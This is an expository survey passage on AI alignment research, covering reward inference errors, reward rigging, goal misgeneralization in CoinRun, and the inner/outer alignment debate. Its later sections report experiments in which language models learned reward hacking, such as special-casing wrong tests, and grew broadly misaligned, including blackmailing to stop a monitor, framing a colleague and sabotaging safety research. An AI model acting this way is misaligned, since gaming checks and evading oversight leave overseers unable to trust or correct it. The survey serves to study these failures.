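A small error in the assumed model of human behavior can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, at which point the two are almost unrelated. Equally small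 errors about how actions lead to outcomes can have the same effect.

To see why, write γ for the discount rate and give every situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*). Add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so they don't affect behavior and can't be inferred from it. Suppose a system infers the reward using γ = 0.99 when the person's rate is 0.98. It may return a reward that includes 0.99Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), which wouldn't affect behavior if the rate were 0.99. At the person's true rate, 0.01Φ(*s*′) is left over at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in some situation, each visit there adds 10 to the reward, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

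Small errors in the observed behavior can be even worse, producing a reward error arbitrarily close to 1. For example, two people who are almost indifferent between tea and coffee, one slightly preferring tea and the other coffee, behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. The maximum error matters little here because neither person loses much by getting the wrong drink. It would matter more if they cared a great deal but were bad at choosing.

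These are worst cases, and a system that can rule out strange rewards in advance may avoid them. Hong and Bhatia (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked their theory on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate objected that those conditions include a single best-fitting reward, which real problems usually lack, and a technical requirement that nobody has shown to hold in typical cases. Better models of people therefore probably help, but there is no general guarantee that they do.

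Experiments suggest that assuming the wrong model of human irrationality harms reward inference more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a system given the correct model of how simulated people were irrational with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The loss from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality, some of which even made the reward easier to infer. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a bigger one farther away, and the Boltzmann system inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the bigger one.

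Researchers could realistically get the discount rate wrong. Standard methods assume that each step of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that behavioral research suggests people instead weight a reward *t* steps away by roughly 1/(1 + *kt*). With *k* = 1 per day, somebody would take $10 today over $15 tomorrow, but $15 in 31 days over $10 in 30, and no constant factor can produce both choices.

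### When a system can influence what it learns

In the work discussed so far, the system only observes human behavior. Developers usually learn a reward function first and optimize it afterward, and most analyses assume that separation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at once, so its actions affect which reward function it learns.

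In their example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 by the doctor's. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother. This is true even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up in, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. The child then chooses an action that is worse by both standards.

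Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities, and *unriggable* if they can't. An agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it is considering, but it can still influence what it learns so that its reward is easier to get. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and beforehand the agent can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does so, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the arrangement, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

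The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world fix the right reward function and the agent only gathers evidence about them:

P(*R* | history) = Σ P(*R* | world) × P(world | history),

where the sum runs over the worlds that the agent considers possible. Any learning process can be converted to this form with a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize the reward that somebody will write down in an hour can write it itself. An agent told to maximize the reward they would have written if it had never been switched on gains nothing by doing so.

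The experiment used a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent can fetch money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither, remained undecided and took the money. It expected 4.9 but actually earned −0.1, while the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When all combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but actually earned 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

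The conditions are restrictive. A process that lets people change the reward while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, so the designers must settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The counterfactual version also leaves out anything people learn by watching the AI work, because it relies on what they would have said without it. Developers would give up the ability to make corrections during operation, which is their main protection against having specified the wrong thing.

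### Mistaking means for ends

A person who picks salad over cake may like salad, or may dislike it and want to stay healthy. In the second case salad is only a means to health, and a good assistant would look for a healthy cake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) showed that things can go very badly when a system confuses means with ends.

They distinguish the reward of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards that people anticipate afterward. Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward *M* and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always moves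 on, and in the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues give its average reward as

ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

For *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.97 per step. The intermediate state is unpleasant, but its value is high because it is one step from the goal. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 97 and the goal has a value of 99.

Now suppose the learned reward is a blend of 97% true reward and 3% value, which gives the intermediate state 1.9 and the goal 100. An agent can collect 1.9 on every step by staying in the intermediate state, while moving on earns an average of 1.0 per step, because the agent then has to wait about 100 steps for another chance. So it stays, and this seemingly small error leaves it with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

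Common methods can produce far more than 3%. They assume that people compare two short clips of behavior by the reward within each clip. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, and the clips are single steps from the same state, then unlimited data yield a learned reward equal to the value, up to a constant. With longer clips, the result is a mixture. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, unlike overoptimization of a proxy learned from too little data.

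The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to revisit. They concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend. Their best evidence comes from an earlier Atari experiment, in which an agent trained on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder toward a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute but never cures them, because cured patients leave.

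### Whether approximate values are good enough

One reply is that useful systems don't need exact values. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city. In his Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an ambitious system learns a person's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person dies, while a narrow one learns immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment. Where preferences are inconsistent, the essay's narrow approach requires only that the system do at least as well as a human and make changes that people would reliably recognize as improvements.

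*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes the related argument that much of AI safety will come from AIs rejecting opportunities to go rogue, which they can do without wanting the same long-term outcomes as people.

The reply is strong for assistants that do ordinary tasks under supervision. An assistant that books appointments doesn't need to decide between the four explanations of somebody's lunch. The reply is weaker for systems meant to outperform human experts, because those systems have to depart from what people do, and they can't identify where to depart without a model of human error. A reward that is close to correct also isn't necessarily good enough, since the one in the three-state example was 97% right and produced the worst possible behavior.

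The results have carried over unevenly to preference-trained language models, which are their most important test. The ambiguity between planners and rewards applies to any behavior, including ratings, but developers don't try to resolve it. They treat raters' choices as a noisy report of what is good, which is a normative assumption. Models are also trained on many written descriptions of people's motives and mistakes, and have probably learned many of the assumptions that people share. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which only concerns what can be established from behavior and simplicity.

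Christiano's point about errors has transferred most clearly. A reward model that predicts ratings more accurately also predicts the raters' errors more accurately, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Neither the results about discount rates nor the results on rigging have been tested on chatbots. The discount-rate results matter little when a rater gives one score to a whole answer, because there are no later steps to discount, but they could matter more for agents that work on long tasks. As for rigging, the reward model is usually fixed within a round of training, and the policy gains only by scoring well on it. A policy would therefore have to plan across rounds to benefit from steering the next reward model.

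The conflation of reward and value partly carries over to chatbots. The severe failure, in which the system loops in an intermediate state, requires an interaction longer than a single answer. But raters do judge answers by the consequences they expect, and a chatbot can influence those expectations. *RLHS* (2025) identifies this as a source of misalignment and proposes showing raters a simulation of what would happen next before they judge. Its theoretical analysis finds that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment. But the simulated outcomes come from an AI's model of the world, so the hindsight is only as accurate as that model.

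## Training on a correct reward and getting the wrong goal

To study inner alignment alone, researchers assume the reward is correct. If the system still learns a wrong goal, something else in the training must be the cause.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the split between inner and outer alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They focused on mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search through possible plans for ones that score highly on some objective. Not every network does this. A network that classifies images is probably like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer shaped it to, but doesn't search for anything.

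A network that performs search has its own objective (the mesa-objective), which may differ from the base objective that the training procedure uses to select networks. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is the reward. Inner alignment originally meant making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and either goal earns full reward until the agent meets a blue door.

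Later experimenters dropped the requirement that the network search internally and defined the problem by behavior alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still describes a wrongly specified goal and a wrongly learned goal as separate routes to misaligned AI, and notes that one system can have both.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else, so the reward is correct if the developers want the agent to get coins. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. In the tests, the researchers put it in a random reachable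 place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward could not have prevented this. On the training levels, every attempt earns the same whether the reward is for touching the coin or for reaching the end of the level. A training procedure that uses only those levels therefore receives identical data whichever reward the developers intended, and it will produce the same policy. Once the coin moves, that policy can't be right for both rewards. Which behavior the policy learns depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than moving to a coin.

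Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the outcome. The reward function was the same, but in those levels pursuing one goal could earn a different reward from pursuing the other.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy of moving right and sometimes jumping got it in 55.5%. They thought the trained agent probably did better because it was more skilled at avoiding hazards.

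Two parts of the agent learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward. The actor, which chose the moves, learned to move right. The critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the actor's training, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. It gave its highest estimates near that wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went straight through and kept going, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

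In another of their experiments, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Marklund and colleagues studied a similar confusion of means with ends, but here the reward was correct and the confusion arose during training.

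### Underspecified rather than incorrect

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They say a system misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting with a little tuning, but behaves there as though it has a different goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. The training feedback is correct, but several goals fit it.

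Their examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains enough information to tell that goal from the right one. In one small simulated world, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around, and tested it on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had eaten some apples and had never earned anything for a shield. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

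The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first replied, "What's 6?" In a third case, which the researchers had not designed to fail, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the whole time that it was losing reward.

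One of their cases suggests how hard the split can be to apply. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be an inner failure. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would be an outer failure. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

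More varied training data usually helps, if developers know what to vary. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But it is much harder to anticipate every feature of the world that stays constant in training and may change later. Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce the need for this with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. It compares the training levels with 50 unlabeled test levels and proposes two candidate goals. A person still has to pick one, because the reward doesn't determine which is intended. The agent then got the coin 71.7% of the time. They describe the problem as solved, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

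Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had built many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little evidence of how often a correct reward produces the wrong goal in practice. They do establish that a correct reward isn't sufficient to produce the right one.

### Turner's objection to the split

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that researchers should stop aiming for either inner or outer alignment. Turner was criticizing the strategy of writing a reward function that captures very accurately what people want, training an AI with it, and getting the AI to care only about maximizing that function.

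Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, and they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A perfectly inner-aligned AI wants high grades, so if some plan would trick the grader into a higher estimate than any honest plan could earn, the AI has a reason to find it. Turner was 95% confident that graders of real-world tasks always have such weaknesses. An AI that wanted diamonds would have no reason to trick the grader. Success at inner alignment therefore raises the standard that outer alignment has to meet, the same kind of interaction as in the theory of second best.

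Turner also denied that a reward has to express the goal, comparing the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In training, a reward makes the computations that led to the rewarded behavior more likely to recur. For example, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

The last argument is that people have reward circuitry in their brains but don't usually maximize its output. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends isn't maximizing it. One patient who could stimulate her own brain with an electrode came close, and she neglected her family and her health for two years. In these terms, human values are an inner alignment failure, but Turner pointed out that they are also the only human-compatible values anybody has seen arise.

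This is good evidence that a mind's values can differ from its reward, but weaker evidence that developers should rely on that difference. Human values are by definition whatever the human process produced, so that process could hardly have failed to produce them, whereas a developer has to instill values chosen in advance. Turner estimated this evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds. A reviewer of the essay accepted the chisel argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that developers have even less control over what a system learns than they had thought.

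Part of the dispute is about definitions. Hubinger had already said that "our biggest mistake" was using terminology that presumes developers should find an aligned loss function (a score that training is meant to lower) and then a model that optimizes it. Hubinger also offered Turner a looser definition, under which the reward only has to describe the intended goal. If a person rewards an agent for touching gold coins, the aim is an agent that pursues gold coins, and it doesn't matter that a fake video could fool the person. Turner disagreed with this much less, though Hubinger still expected that developers would have to worry about such tricks in practice.

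### Replacing goals with behavior

One reply keeps a two-step plan but removes the AI's goals from it. The first step, reward specification, is to find a function *J* that scores whole policies, such that every policy with a nearly maximal score is acceptable. The second, adequate policy learning, is to find a policy π with such a score. In symbols, if every policy with

*J*(π) ≥ *J*max − ε

is acceptable, and training produces a policy that meets this condition, then that policy is acceptable. The reasoning holds whatever the policy wants. The proposal accepts Turner's point that inner alignment is unnecessary, since a computer simulation of a decent person would be safe while having many goals of its own. Inner alignment isn't sufficient either. An AI with the right goal could still remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop corrosion, having forgotten that people breathe it.

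*J* now also covers situations that never come up in training. For CoinRun, *J* would average over levels with the coin anywhere, so a policy of running right would score badly. The failure is then clearly one of policy learning, and we can say this without deciding what goal the agent had.

This definition is better than the original, but it is very demanding. Someone has to evaluate a policy in situations that nobody has sampled, and the proposal is to write a formal model of the world and prove that the policy performs well in it. Turner's worry about graders also applies here, because a policy might recognize the differences between the model and the real world and behave well only in the model. The proponent conceded this but argued that a good model limits the damage. If the model's probability for every possible outcome is within 1 percentage point of the truth, the real chance of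 disaster is at most 1 point higher than the calculated one. That is correct if the 1-point limit covers the whole deployment. If the limit applies to each step, the errors can add up. At 0.01 percentage points per step, they could total 100 points after 10,000 steps, so the limit would guarantee nothing. Other researchers would replace outer alignment with low-stakes alignment, which assumes that no single mistake does much harm.

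Turner and the defenders of the split agree on a good deal in practice. Turner accepted that developers should reward a chess program for winning and that, other things being equal, rewarding good behavior is better than rewarding bad. The two sides disagree about how much a correct reward accomplishes.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Turner wrote that the chisel view would look less promising if it did not produce new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. An especially relevant result did not come until 2025, when a team Turner mentored tested whether a model could learn to cheat from training data in which every answer was honest.

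The experiment used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. A program can pass it only by treating that input as a special case, which is a form of reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The team told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing a wrong one. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
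2. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a language model to detect hacks, and removed all they found. They also inspected the data by hand and caught two or three hacks that the language model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the prompt that encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. Training on the model's honest solutions with the same prompt used to generate them reduced hacking, as one would expect.

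The final answers were honest, but the reasoning was often not focused on honest work. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered a workaround before rejecting it. Other traces looked innocent, including seven of ten that the team sampled at random.

A simple calculation shows how honest answers could increase hacking. Suppose a model focuses on the tests in a fraction *f* of its reasoning, hacks with probability *h* when it does, and hacks with probability *g* when it doesn't. Its hack rate is

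*f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *g*.

Training on honest answers should lower the model's hack rate both when it focuses on the tests (*h*) and when it doesn't (*g*), but training on test-focused reasoning raises how often it focuses on them (*f*). In an invented example, *f* rises from 10% to 50%, *h* falls from 50% to 30%, and *g* falls from 2% to 1%, so the overall hack rate rises from 6.8% to 15.5%. If *f* had started at 90%, the same training would have reduced the overall hack rate from 45.2% to 15.5%.

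Results with other models fit this pattern. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hack less. With every starting model, removing the prompt before training led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, usually occurs when the same base model produced the data, so the effect on other models suggests that subliminal learning isn't the full explanation.

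Readers proposed other explanations for the results. One was that filtering for honest solutions had left mostly problems that are hard to hack. On those problems, the closest the model could get to hacking would be talking about it, and training would reward that talk. The team replied that, with ten attempts at each problem, they could often find an honest solution even where hacking was common.

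Another reader found the result unsurprising because developers already train models on outputs produced with a special prompt so that the models behave as if the prompt were always there. A third suspected that hacks had slipped through the filter, but the team had checked by hand and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where telling a hack from an honest answer required no judgment.

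Several readers asked for an experiment that trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. The team agreed this would be valuable but had not run it. They had tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and they thought the mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

Unlike in CoinRun, the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so unfamiliar situations don't explain the result. Whether the labels were "perfect" depends on whether a label should cover the reasoning as well as the answer. The labels were correct about the answers, but nobody had scored the reasoning, which training also reinforced.

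### When hacking spreads to other behavior

If a model can learn to cheat from correct feedback, it might learn something worse from flawed feedback. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment. Here the assumption of a correct reward is false, and the question is how far the damage extends beyond the tasks where the reward was wrong.

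Outsiders could not check the result directly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute therefore reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which was to exit the program before the tests ran.

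The models learned about the loopholes in different ways. In one setting, the prompt described them and asked the model not to use them. In another, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks. A third setting, the result of a configuration error, combined the two.

All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The team then ran six tests of wider misalignment. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would monitor it. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for a violation, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned responses across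 the six tests:

| How the model learned about the hacks | Overall score | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (most misaligned runs) | 4.0–6.4% | 1–18% | 4–27% |
| Synthetic documents | 5.7–12.8% | 4–15% | 15–65% |
| Both | 2.3–14.8% | 2–14% | 0–71% |

A single test can account for most of the average. In the run where the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, the framing test contributed 10.8 of the average's 12.8 points.

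To isolate the effect of hacking, the team also trained baseline models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. After training on synthetic documents, the larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its baseline. The smaller one had higher misalignment scores, but its baseline had also drifted toward misalignment, so the effect of hacking was less clear. In the combined setting, the larger GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned. Training on the documents had also raised two models' misalignment scores before any hacking, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Golechha and colleagues concluded that reward hacking appeared consistently but wider misalignment did not.

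The effect may be weak partly because of the models and the tests. When the team trained the larger Olmo model on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, its score rose by only about 4 points. The team had also replaced the original graders, which had flagged confused or garbled answers, with a stricter one that counted only clear ill intent.

A later experiment found a stronger effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with tests they had made incorrect. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, clearly higher than models trained with the loopholes closed. The UK team used a different measure, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable.

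They also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still hacked and earned reward for it, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to hack. One interpretation is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns to be a rule breaker, while a model that hacks with permission learns something narrower.

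Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. Afterward, the model spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. The model's statements about hacking were therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

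Hacking can also spread without wider misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used a small open testbed, found that models that learned to hack in training also hacked robustly in new domains.

### How far the reward and the goal can be separated

Demonstrations in simple games, and later in language models, have shown that a correct reward can fail to determine which goal a model learns. How often this happens in ordinary training is unknown, because researchers designed most of the demonstrations to produce the failure.

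It is harder to defend the idea that developers can first get the reward right and then deal with the goal separately, partly because "correct" can mean several things. The CoinRun reward was correct for every possible level, but the training levels didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The honest coding data covered the right kind of problem and included a correct judgment of every answer, but no judgment of the reasoning. A developer who assumes a correct reward has to say which of these gaps the assumption closes, much as Armstrong's physicists had to say what they meant by having solved chain reactions.

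The quality of the reward still matters, since closing the loopholes kept Jose and Stastny's models from becoming broadly misaligned. But changing the prompt also prevented this, even with the loopholes left open, so the same flawed reward can produce quite different dispositions depending on the context in which the model receives it. Developers may therefore be able to limit the harm from a reward they can't fix. Inoculation prompting is the best candidate so far, but it isn't yet dependable. The UK team tried it on the smaller Olmo model and saw no clear benefit.

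## Planning as if a model's knowledge could be read out

A developer who can't rely on a correct reward to produce the right goal might check the goal by looking inside the trained network. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside networks. It can't yet reliably identify what a model knows or what goal it has, but several alignment plans assume it can.

### Rewiring the goal

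The boldest of these plans is "Retarget the Search", from John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had noticed that people tend to describe a complicated training scheme and then add that good interpretability tools would make it work much better. With tools that good, Wentworth argued, developers could skip the scheme and set the AI's goal directly. The plan assumes that networks form many of the concepts people use. It also assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which accepts a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would then take three steps:

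1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it pursues that concept.

If the plan works, it eliminates the inner alignment problem, because developers set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training produces it. Outer alignment remains a problem, since somebody still has to choose the target. Wentworth didn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

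In the comments, readers doubted that trained networks contain such a search process. One pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten and pick the best, but then most of the work is in proposing those ten, and changing the goal used for the final choice may accomplish little. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search relies on specialized knowledge about winning. That knowledge and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were instead to get as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever two points one wants to connect. People also redirect their own problem-solving all the time. One person's job had ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days'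 notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas.

*Searching for Goals*, a small experiment, gives the skeptics some support. It looked for the goals of a small agent in a toy world and tried to change them. The experimenter could at least partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes but found no sign of long-range planning. A larger system may well plan more. *The pointer resolution problem* raises a different worry, that an AI may have concepts for the things people care about but these may be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

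Retarget the Search also gains nothing from partial success in interpretability, because it can't use crude evidence. An AI in a debate could use such evidence, for instance by pointing out that its opponent is thinking about how to make pathogens. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this and on whether the search process exists.

### The diamond in the vault

Other plans need only honest answers to questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on alignment theory, described the problem of getting such answers in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the report's example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good.

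Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one lets a thief put a fake screen in front of the camera and take the diamond. The video still seems to show the diamond in place, so people approve the plan. But the predictor must have represented the screen somehow to predict what the camera would show. Information like this, which a model has and uses but does not necessarily report, is called latent knowledge.

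An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into words. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to predict what a person would believe after seeing them.

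| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake screen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people can't label the third correctly. As with the coin at the end of the level, both candidates fit the data equally well. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator fits better, because it copies their mistakes.

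Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would favor an honest reporter over one that simulates a person. Somebody could operate the vault, trick other people, and then label the videos with what really happened. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating an extremely careful person who considers every trick a human could think of. It would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands, which a superhuman AI might use. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might still learn things that would take far more computation to explain.

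Researchers also considered penalties that might favor the direct translator, such as a penalty on complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person. But translation gets more complex as the predictor's representation of the world diverges from ours, and past some point simulating a person is simpler. One proposal in a later contest for solutions was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

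ARC wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so a counterexample of this sort only has to be possible. These arguments therefore don't show that simple training would fail in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### What ARC assumed in turn

ARC hoped to use an honest reporter to build a reward. People with AI help would first acquire whatever knowledge a dangerous AI would have gained from its training. The reporter would translate this knowledge into familiar terms, and people would score predicted futures by asking whether humans stay safe and keep their options open. Developers would then train a new AI on the scores. Christiano and colleagues thought eliciting the knowledge was much of the plan's difficulty.

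To study that step, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly ignores labeling errors, although such errors favor the human simulator. It assumes that debate and similar schemes for training AI assistants work as well as anyone could hope. It considers only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and it offers no formal definition of knowledge.

Most of the report also assumes that the predictor reasons with one large probability model, which leaves the problem of matching its concepts to ours. A real predictor might instead contain learned optimizers with goals of their own. Christiano and colleagues were "fairly skeptical" of research that assumes either problem away to study the other, because key difficulties could "slip through the conceptual cracks". They still worked mainly on matching concepts, and said they could not tell whether this problem was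 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Looking for truth without labels

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe to recognize truth without telling it any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and gives the activations for each version to the probe. If the probe assigns the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, training minimizes

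(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

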